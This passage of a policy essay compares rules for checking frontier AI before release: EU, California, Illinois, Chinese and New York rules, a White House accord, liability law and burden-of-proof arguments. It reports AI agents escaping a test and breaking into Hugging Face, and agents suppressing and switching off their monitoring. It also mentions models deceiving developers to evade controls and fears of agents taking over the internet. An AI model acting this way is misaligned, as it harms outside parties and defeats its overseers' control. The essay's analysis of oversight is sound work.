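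Fewer cases require a notified body, a testing organisation approved by a member state. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance, can avoid using one only by fully applying the official European technical standards. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that product already needs, so a notified body that examines a medical device also examines its AI.

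These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were late. EU legislators postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a hiring tool can go on sale in the EU without a conformity assessment under the Act.

### The largest general-purpose models in the EU

The Act treats general-purpose models separately, since nobody can list all their uses in advance. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it, including by attacking it, and to reduce the risks the tests reveal. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

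A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how developers can comply with the Act. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies, while one that doesn't must show this in some other way. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release, in which they must justify their conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. This is probably the closest any Western law comes to requiring a safety case, although the developer still sets the level of risk it will accept.

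The code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is at least about as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model whose risks it has already found acceptable.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

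The exception for similar models saves a lot of repeated work on minor updates, but it relies on the developer to make the comparison, and outside evaluation is supposed to check the developer's judgement. The exception for missing evaluators could easily apply, because so few evaluators exist. A developer that uses it must count the missing evaluation against its model, but the code doesn't set how much weight to give it.

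After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside assessors have usually had to negotiate for this kind of access. The exception for similar models applies to this requirement too.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code if needed. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or recall it. The British and American government institutes have no comparable right of access. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the public may have been using it for months by the time the Commission has asked for documents and arranged its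 own tests.

### Publishing a plan and keeping to it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

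The law's most useful effect is that a company that breaks its own published framework also breaks state law. That gives some legal force to documents like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which companies had previously been free to ignore. But companies can still change these documents. After a significant change, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could weaken a safeguard and still comply.

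SB 53 also covers some risks that arise before release. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from using models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, a loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it fell outside this part of the definition. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

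New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The shorter deadline should help when a developer knows something has gone wrong. It would have helped less with the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible.

### Compulsory audits, and who may carry them out

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring frontier developers to submit their work to an outside auditor every year. Its SB 315 includes rules on what the auditor can see, how long records must be kept and what must be published, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, so it has an interest in presenting the result as important.

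The coalition says the auditor's job is to verify that a company follows the law and its own safety protocols. That is useful, but a company with weak protocols could follow them perfectly and get a clean audit. An annual audit is also badly timed for deciding whether a particular model is ready. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a month of its first warning, so an annual auditor would most likely have examined the release decision much later.

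Auditors also need a standard to audit against. The Transparency Coalition regards the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, as the only generally recognised one for AI. It dates from 2023, is voluntary and is now under revision. California has therefore started with rules for the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency is to bring together working groups to draw up standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only requires a state commission to study licensing and recommend legislation, which the coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027.

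The ban on unregistered auditors should make it harder for firms without relevant skills to sell reassuring reports. But if the state defines "audit" broadly, a university group might also have to register before reviewing a developer's safeguards. Slow or expensive registration could delay or discourage such reviews, even when the group does good work.

The federal FRONTIER Act, which would provide for independent verification organisations nationwide, was still a bill in autumn 2026, so it imposed no duties.

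### China's test before release

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the service to the public. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Before deciding whether to accept the filing, the regulator reviews it and can try out the service.

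The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and contains actual pass marks. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and then run several tests:

- It draws at least 1,000 of the questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It draws at least 300 questions from a separate set that the system ought to refuse, and the system must refuse at least 95% of them.
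- It draws at least 300 harmless questions, many of them on sensitive subjects, and the system may refuse no more than 5%.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is a sensible addition, because a system that refused everything would otherwise score very well. Fixed pass marks also let two assessors check each other's work.

The pass marks are less strict than they look. A service whose answers are acceptable 89% of the time would pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six by chance. A service can also pass while answering 5% of the questions it should refuse, and a persistent attacker needs only one useful answer. The company also writes its own test questions, so it can prepare for them.

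The tests also focus on different risks from those that worry Western frontier developers. Most of the 31 risks concern what a service says, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. None of the pass marks covers how well a model can break into a computer network or whether it would undermine its own monitors. The rules also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test as OpenAI's did, the rules would not yet have required this assessment, because the developer would not have been offering anything to the public.

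China's example therefore shows that a government can make release depend on a test, even with a large number of services. It is much weaker evidence that a government could do this for the dangers SB 53 covers, since nobody has an agreed test for those. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that even experts find it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. A law can set a pass mark for such an evaluation, but passing would not show that a system is safe if the evaluation is unreliable.

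### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A legal commentary in the National Law Review sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that get into systems in ways nobody intended.
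- An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and public companies have used a similar arrangement for years. This one covers training as well as deployment, so it applies earlier than most release rules. The board's involvement also matters because directors can overrule an executive who wants to launch.

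The accord's main weakness is its lack of detail. It doesn't define an independent auditor, require particular methods or oblige anyone to publish the results. A company could hire an auditor, receive a critical report, show it to the board committee and tell the public only that an audit had taken place. The accord also doesn't require the committee to respond to a serious problem in any particular way, such as by delaying a release. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no agency supervises it and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

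The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Requiring the structure would be fairly easy, since a legislature can mandate a board committee without knowing anything about AI. Deciding what the auditor has to test would be much harder, for the same reasons that it is hard to set a pass mark.

If a company falsely tells customers that it has kept a voluntary promise, a state can sue it for deception. California has made a roughly similar claim against OpenAI, although it concerns the company's earlier statements about safety, not the accord.

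### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

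The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its title page, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law covers public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but the state could still use it, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes.

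Both sides agree that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that one of the two models involved had not been released to the public, so a law that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

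The rest is still allegation. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", which means that it believes them but has not yet proved them in court. It alleges that:

- the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment with safeguards removed;
- OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before, that agents had already escaped;
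- it broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled;
- it obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have and one that broke into a company could each count as one loss of control. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to give it details of all the incidents, so the state may not know how serious most of them were.

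OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's models have also broken into outside organisations during tests, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But that is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what the company told them and what it knew at the time.

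Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A developer's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. That is a drawback of bringing such cases under general laws, and a good argument for making the disclosures compulsory, since a company then can't protect itself by withholding them.

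The state wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe a total of only $400,000. They could owe far more if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who received one. Either way, an order that controlled how OpenAI trains and tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

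In the public nuisance claim Bonta filed, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. If the court accepts this, developers would have to think about the safety of strangers from the moment they start testing, whatever the laws on release require.

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City already requires audits for a much simpler kind of AI system. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

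To test how well this worked, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 13 notices to applicants and 18 audit reports, so they found audits for fewer than 5% of the employers.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no automated tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool, since it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is correct. This is arguably worse than a high rate of proven violations, which the city could at least act on.

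Employers also had reasons not to publish. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with a bad result, but the published figures might help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. The penalty for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day can count as a separate violation. An employer with worrying results could easily decide that not publishing would cost less.

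In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and the responsible department had received only two in about two years, which is not very surprising because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. The department also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline to report problems, it failed to pass three-quarters of them to the right department.

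Illinois should be able to avoid some of this. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they are well known, so a missing audit would be easy to notice. Their audit results will also get far more attention than an ordinary employer's. But a fine that does little to deter an employer would do even less to deter a frontier developer, so the state would need stronger penalties than New York City's.

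The comptroller's findings are more worrying for the frontier laws. The city's officials and the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies under a law that requires a fairly simple statistical test, and the auditors found at least 17 times as many possible problems as the officials did. Officials in Illinois will have the much harder task of judging whether an auditor has properly examined a frontier developer's safeguards, and they will need staff who can do it.

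## Who should have to prove that a system is safe

Most laws on frontier AI specify what developers must document, but they rarely settle who should prevail when the evidence could support either side, as it often does. In its May 2026 review, for example, METR thought Anthropic's claim about automated research was plausible but inadequately proven. Anthropic might well have had to delay the model's release if it had needed to prove the claim first, whereas the release would have gone ahead if a regulator had needed to disprove it.

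### What a burden of proof consists of

Lawyers distinguish between a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade someone with it. California's SB 53 imposes only the first on frontier developers. They must publish risk summaries, but no official has to find those summaries convincing before a release.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. A claimant in an American civil case usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The standard of proof is separate from how much risk is acceptable. A law could accept a 1% chance that a system is unsafe and still require near-certainty that the chance is no higher than 1%. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks without specifying how much risk is acceptable or how certain it has to be that the risk is that low.

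Every rule also has a default, which applies when nobody proves the system safe or unsafe. For frontier models in the United States, the default is that the developer may release the model. A company can adopt a stricter default, but it can also abandon it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### How much doubt should stop a release

Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would cost society L, that holding back a safe one would cost D, and that the other two outcomes cost nothing. D is a real cost, because people go without whatever good the system would have done. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, releasing it has an expected cost of pL and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Releasing it is better when pL < (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

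p < D/(D + L)

If releasing an unsafe system is 99 times as costly as holding back a safe one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

Now suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 0.5% and 3%. The developer can't prove that p is below 1%, and the regulator can't prove that it is above 1%. The system therefore stays off the market if the developer has the burden of proof and goes on sale if the regulator has it, although the evidence and the costs are the same.

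Who has the burden of proof matters most when the standard of proof is high. If every value of p between 0.5% and 3% is equally likely, there is an 80% chance that p is above 1%. When each side only has to show that its claim is more likely than not, the regulator can show that p is above 1% and the developer can't show that it is below, so the system stays off the market whoever has the burden. When the standard is 95% certainty, neither side can prove its claim, so the outcome depends on who has the burden.

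Whether the burden of proof should fall on the developer depends on what the evidence leaves open as well as on how bad a disaster would be, so a large L doesn't always justify putting it there. Suppose D is 1, L is 99, and the evidence places p between 0.5% and 3%. If p is really 3%, the average loss is 2 higher from releasing the system than from holding it back. If p is really 0.5%, the average loss is 0.5 higher from holding it back, so caution is the smaller mistake. But if the evidence had placed p between 0.1% and 1.2%, the worst mistake from releasing would add 0.2 to the average loss, while the worst from holding back would add 0.9.

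### Developers prove safety before release

American drug law shows why a legislature might make companies prove that their products are safe. In 1937 a US company sold a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The law did not require a test for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to reject a drug, so the company could sell it if the review took longer. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

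*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators choose the categories of AI risk and set a limit for each, and that developers show their risk is below those limits. Its example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Under the release rule, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the disaster would be about 100,000 times as bad as holding back a safe system. Developers could support their case with evidence from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency plans.

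The best argument for making the developer prove that a system is safe is that it gives the developer an incentive to produce clear evidence. The developer has the model, the records and the people who understand them, and when unclear evidence blocks a release, it has a strong reason to make that evidence clearer. If the release could go ahead despite unclear evidence, the developer would have a reason to stop testing, since another test could only cause it trouble.

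The most common objection is that nobody can prove an AI system safe. Wasil and colleagues borrow partly from nuclear regulation, which requires a reactor design to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but the parts of a language model have no comparable failure rates. The example limits also have no time period, so it is unclear whether 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, each year or a company's whole existence. About 300,000 test runs without a particular kind of failure could support a limit that low for that failure under test conditions, but no test run can include an actual epidemic.

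Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees for frontier systems are rare. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also calls for developers to prove safety, but says that watertight arguments for very advanced models may not be possible by the time someone can train them. If so, strictly requiring such arguments would in effect ban training those models, and legislators who want a ban should say so.

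A developer can make its case easier to prove by claiming less. It may be unable to show that a model is safe to release to everyone but able to show that it is safe to release to 200 vetted security researchers whose sessions it monitors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that requiring proof could therefore encourage phased releases. Limiting access in this way works fairly well against misuse but less well against a model that acts on its own, since trusted users can set such a model running as easily as anyone else.

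Opponents also argue that prior approval would entrench the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers and the tests. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and add that if many products depend on a few approved models, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Supporters reply that the rules would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, whose developers have already spent hundreds of millions of dollars. This answers the worry about start-ups as long as the computing threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones. *Certified Safe* lists the possible failure of that threshold among the main problems with its own plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported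 licensing. He may have been sincere, but a licence is a smaller obstacle for a market leader than for a newcomer.

A regulator may also lack the knowledge to judge what developers submit, but it would need even more to prove danger, because it would have to build the case as well as judge it. More seriously, a regulator without enough knowledge may approve whatever it gets. *Certified Safe* takes the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft as its model. That agency approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the detailed checking to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An official certificate based on the company's own judgement could be worse than none, because the public will trust a certified system more.

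Requiring approval only for release also leaves a developer free to use an unapproved model for its own research. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that the regulator authorise training as well, and *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would prohibit training above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer first gave evidence of safety. This would close the gap, but the developer would have to argue that a model is safe before it exists, when the evidence is weakest.

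### Regulators show danger before they intervene

People who favour innovation without prior permission would let developers release a model unless the government could show it was dangerous. They point out that regulators notice the harm from a bad approval much more easily than the harm from a good product that never appeared, so regulators with the power to refuse approval will tend to refuse too often.

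Narayanan and Kapoor defend this view more carefully. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is no comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe, so forecasts are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. If one expert puts p at 0.01% and another at 10%, they would reach opposite decisions under the release rule. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

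*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the government needs a stronger case for a restriction when it addresses harms that haven't happened, limits people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. The paper describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages, because criminals might use encryption. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

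Narayanan and Kapoor instead want resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their orders more carefully, and hospitals and power grid operators could get help finding flaws in their software. Unlike a ban on releases, these measures would still be useful if an attacker had a foreign or stolen model, or used no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also think open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

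Under this allocation, regulators have to show that a system is dangerous, which they can't do if the evidence is inside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this by supporting transparency requirements, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In effect, developers would have to produce evidence, and the government would still have to make the case that a system is dangerous. This division seems reasonable for harms that society can notice in time and reverse.

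Requiring proof of danger before restricting a release is much less reasonable when the harm could kill thousands of people at once, because the first convincing proof may be the harm itself. Building resilience would reduce this risk, but those who recommend it admit that the federal government's record on it has been underwhelming. Without that preparation, a country that declines to restrict releases remains exposed to the harm.

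The Hugging Face attack also weakens part of their argument. They wrote two months before it and were mostly concerned with misuse. They objected that restrictions on developers fall on the people who build tools instead of the criminals who abuse them. But OpenAI's own agents carried out this attack, so a rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would have restricted the party responsible.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to their starting point, arguing that AI's gradual effects so far don't show that it will behave like earlier technologies. Its author still thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, partly because slowing down could leave a country's defences behind its adversaries' weapons. So how unusual someone thinks AI is doesn't by itself determine who they think should have to prove that a system is safe.

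### Courts settle the harm afterwards

Under a liability system, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval but has to pay if the model injures someone. Nobody has to forecast a catastrophe, since a court looks at an injury that has already happened. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes also has a reason to follow the release rule voluntarily, using knowledge that no regulator has.

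A developer rarely expects to pay for all the harm its system causes. Some injured people never learn what caused their injury, some can't prove it, and some win a judgment that the company can't pay. If the developer pays a fraction q of the harm, considers only its own costs, and loses as much from a delay as society does, it will release a system when p < D/(D + qL). With L still 99 times D and q at a quarter, the threshold rises from 1% to about 3.9%, so the developer would release the system in the earlier example even if p were 3%.

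Causation is probably the hardest thing for an injured person to prove. Someone who loses their savings to a convincing scam may suspect that AI wrote the messages but not know which company's model it was. Narayanan and Kapoor list uncertainty about causation among the limits of liability, along with liability's tendency to discourage useful development.

Liability is also a poor substitute for checks before release when it comes to the worst harms. A court can award money to a dead person's family, but it can't undo the death. A disaster on the scale that OpenAI calls severe could cost more than any developer owns, and once a possible loss exceeds everything a company has, a larger loss gives it no more reason to be careful. Legislators could require insurance, but an insurer would need the same probabilities that nobody can estimate.

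Liability has more to offer for ordinary injuries. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, and European politicians were still arguing about liability in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the centre-right says the AI Act is enough. The AI Act may prevent some injuries, but compensation depends on other laws (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), one of which was about to change.

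### How the EU's new directive helps injured people

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including cloud services, and treats AI providers as manufacturers, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

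The directive makes these things easier to prove. For example, if a woman follows a health chatbot's advice on combining two medicines and ends up in hospital, the conversation and her medical records should be enough to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of advice about medicines and complaints from other users. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but it can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand.

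The court presumes that the chatbot was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows either an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Once a defect is proven and the injury is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

A further presumption could matter most for AI. Even with the developer's documents, the injured person might find it excessively difficult to prove that the system was defective or that the defect caused her harm, because the system is so complex. If she can show that either is likely, the court must presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The burden of persuasion thus starts with the injured person and can move to the company, which has most of the evidence.

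The manufacturer also has to prove its own defences. One is that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may appeal to AI developers, because they often can't predict what a model will do. But if the manufacturer still controls the product after release, the relevant time includes that period, so the defence becomes weaker as researchers learn to find such faults. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release if its own software update caused it.

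The directive should raise q in the release rule. If developers paid three-quarters of the harm instead of a quarter, their threshold would fall from 3.9% to about 1.3%. The real effect is impossible to know yet. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that the presumptions might significantly lighten the claimant's burden of proof in practice, but it also reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted the national law that puts the directive into effect. The directive might also discourage testing, because a court can order disclosure only of evidence that exists, and a developer might decide not to run a test whose result could hurt it. But a developer with no tests will struggle to rebut a presumption.

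The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data that aren't used purely for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover money an AI agent loses by making a bad purchase. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for a time. An injured person may therefore have to establish when a model went on the market to know which rules apply, although a substantial later change can bring an old product under the new rules.

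### Certification in return for legal protection

Some proposals combine a check before release with liability afterwards. A developer that volunteers for certification gets some protection if someone later sues. This gives companies an incentive to seek an outside check even when no law requires one.

Three versions of California's SB 813 gave outside review different weight in lawsuits against developers. In March 2025, a certificate from a private body approved by the attorney general would have given the developer immunity from civil claims, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not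 conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from the model. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear, but that courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

Immunity would have been bad for the public. It reduces q to zero, so liability no longer discourages any release, and safety depends entirely on the certifier. The pollution audits in Gujarat showed that certified auditors can be unreliable when companies choose and pay them. A rebuttable presumption is less drastic, but an injured person would have had to prove that a company with an official certificate was careless, probably without seeing the evidence behind the certificate.

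The final version gives developers a weaker reason to get certified, but a court can ask what the auditor examined and give a superficial audit little weight. BSA, a software industry group, objects that this could lead courts to expect every company to get a voluntary audit. That may well happen, and it would be harder on small developers than on frontier ones, but it could be a good result if the audits are good.

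Under the EU directive, breaking a safety law can lead a court to presume a defect, but following the law does not by itself protect the manufacturer unless doing so caused the defect. This seems better than immunity for systems that change as quickly as AI, since a regulator's requirements will often be out of date by the time someone gets hurt.

A mixed scheme can also assign the burden according to the kind of harm. It could require developers to prove safety where a failure might kill thousands of people, while liability rules with an eased burden of proof would cover individual injuries. Much of the disagreement would then be about which models could do harm on that scale, and the regulator would need enough evidence from developers to decide.

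### What the public has to do by default

If developers don't have to prove that a system is safe and regulators lack the evidence to prove that it's dangerous, people discover its remaining faults by using it. Maria Raine's teenage son Adam died by suicide in 2025, and she says that a chatbot coached him. Many parents "did not understand the dangers back then", she said in the Associated Press's *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026). Unlike a parent, a developer can run thousands of test conversations to see how its chatbot responds to a distressed teenager.

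California has tried two ways of moving this work to the companies. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill to keep chatbots from anyone under 18 unless the company could ensure that they would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, which would have required companies to prove safety on these points with near certainty. In September 2026 he signed a law that requires chatbot operators to assess risks before they launch. The new law is an improvement for parents because it makes companies look for dangers, but assessing a risk is a much weaker requirement than showing that it is acceptably low.

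People who discover a fault then have to report it, but they may not know there is anything to report. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 and has 100 million users, it harms 1,000 people. Each sees only one bad conversation and may blame themselves or bad luck. Only the company can see the pattern across all the conversations. Public records are a poor substitute. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't hear about. A compulsory system for reporting harm would be fairly cheap and would help under any of the three allocations.

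The public also bears the losses that nobody has to repay. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to cover what their AI agents lose, and the EU directive won't change that. Customers can choose not to use an agent, but Hugging Face had no choice when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws to recover its costs.

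## How public debate frames readiness

People who argue in public about whether AI is ready are often answering different questions. Some ask whether a particular model has passed its tests, while others ask whether society can cope with it, whether the companies deserve trust, or whether a rival will release something similar first.

### A company's readiness and the world's

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he was its senior adviser on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage, later the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguished OpenAI's readiness to look after increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, which includes regulating OpenAI. He wrote that no frontier developer was ready and that "the world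 is also not ready". He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he added that whether they and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

A developer's tests show very little about whether the world is ready for an AI system. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry about AI is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He would still lose it if those trucks passed every safety test, and probably sooner the better they did.

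This framing is weak because nobody has said how we would know that the world was ready. Brundage named some useful steps, such as more money for the government's AI testing institute, but did not say at what point a release would become acceptable. Without that, a critic can oppose any release by saying the world isn't ready, and a developer can treat the world's readiness as someone else's responsibility.

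### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still mainly asking whether each model was safe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and that the government have the power to block any model whose risks were unacceptable.

By September, Amodei thought this was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). His claim is about the whole field, because even if every model passed its tests, developers could still be building the next one before anyone properly understood the last.

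According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei thought AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but slightly more capable, could take over much of the internet. He wanted to put evaluators inside the companies first, then have developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, with a waiver from competition law. The last step was an agreement with China, which might start with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and go as far as a full pause.

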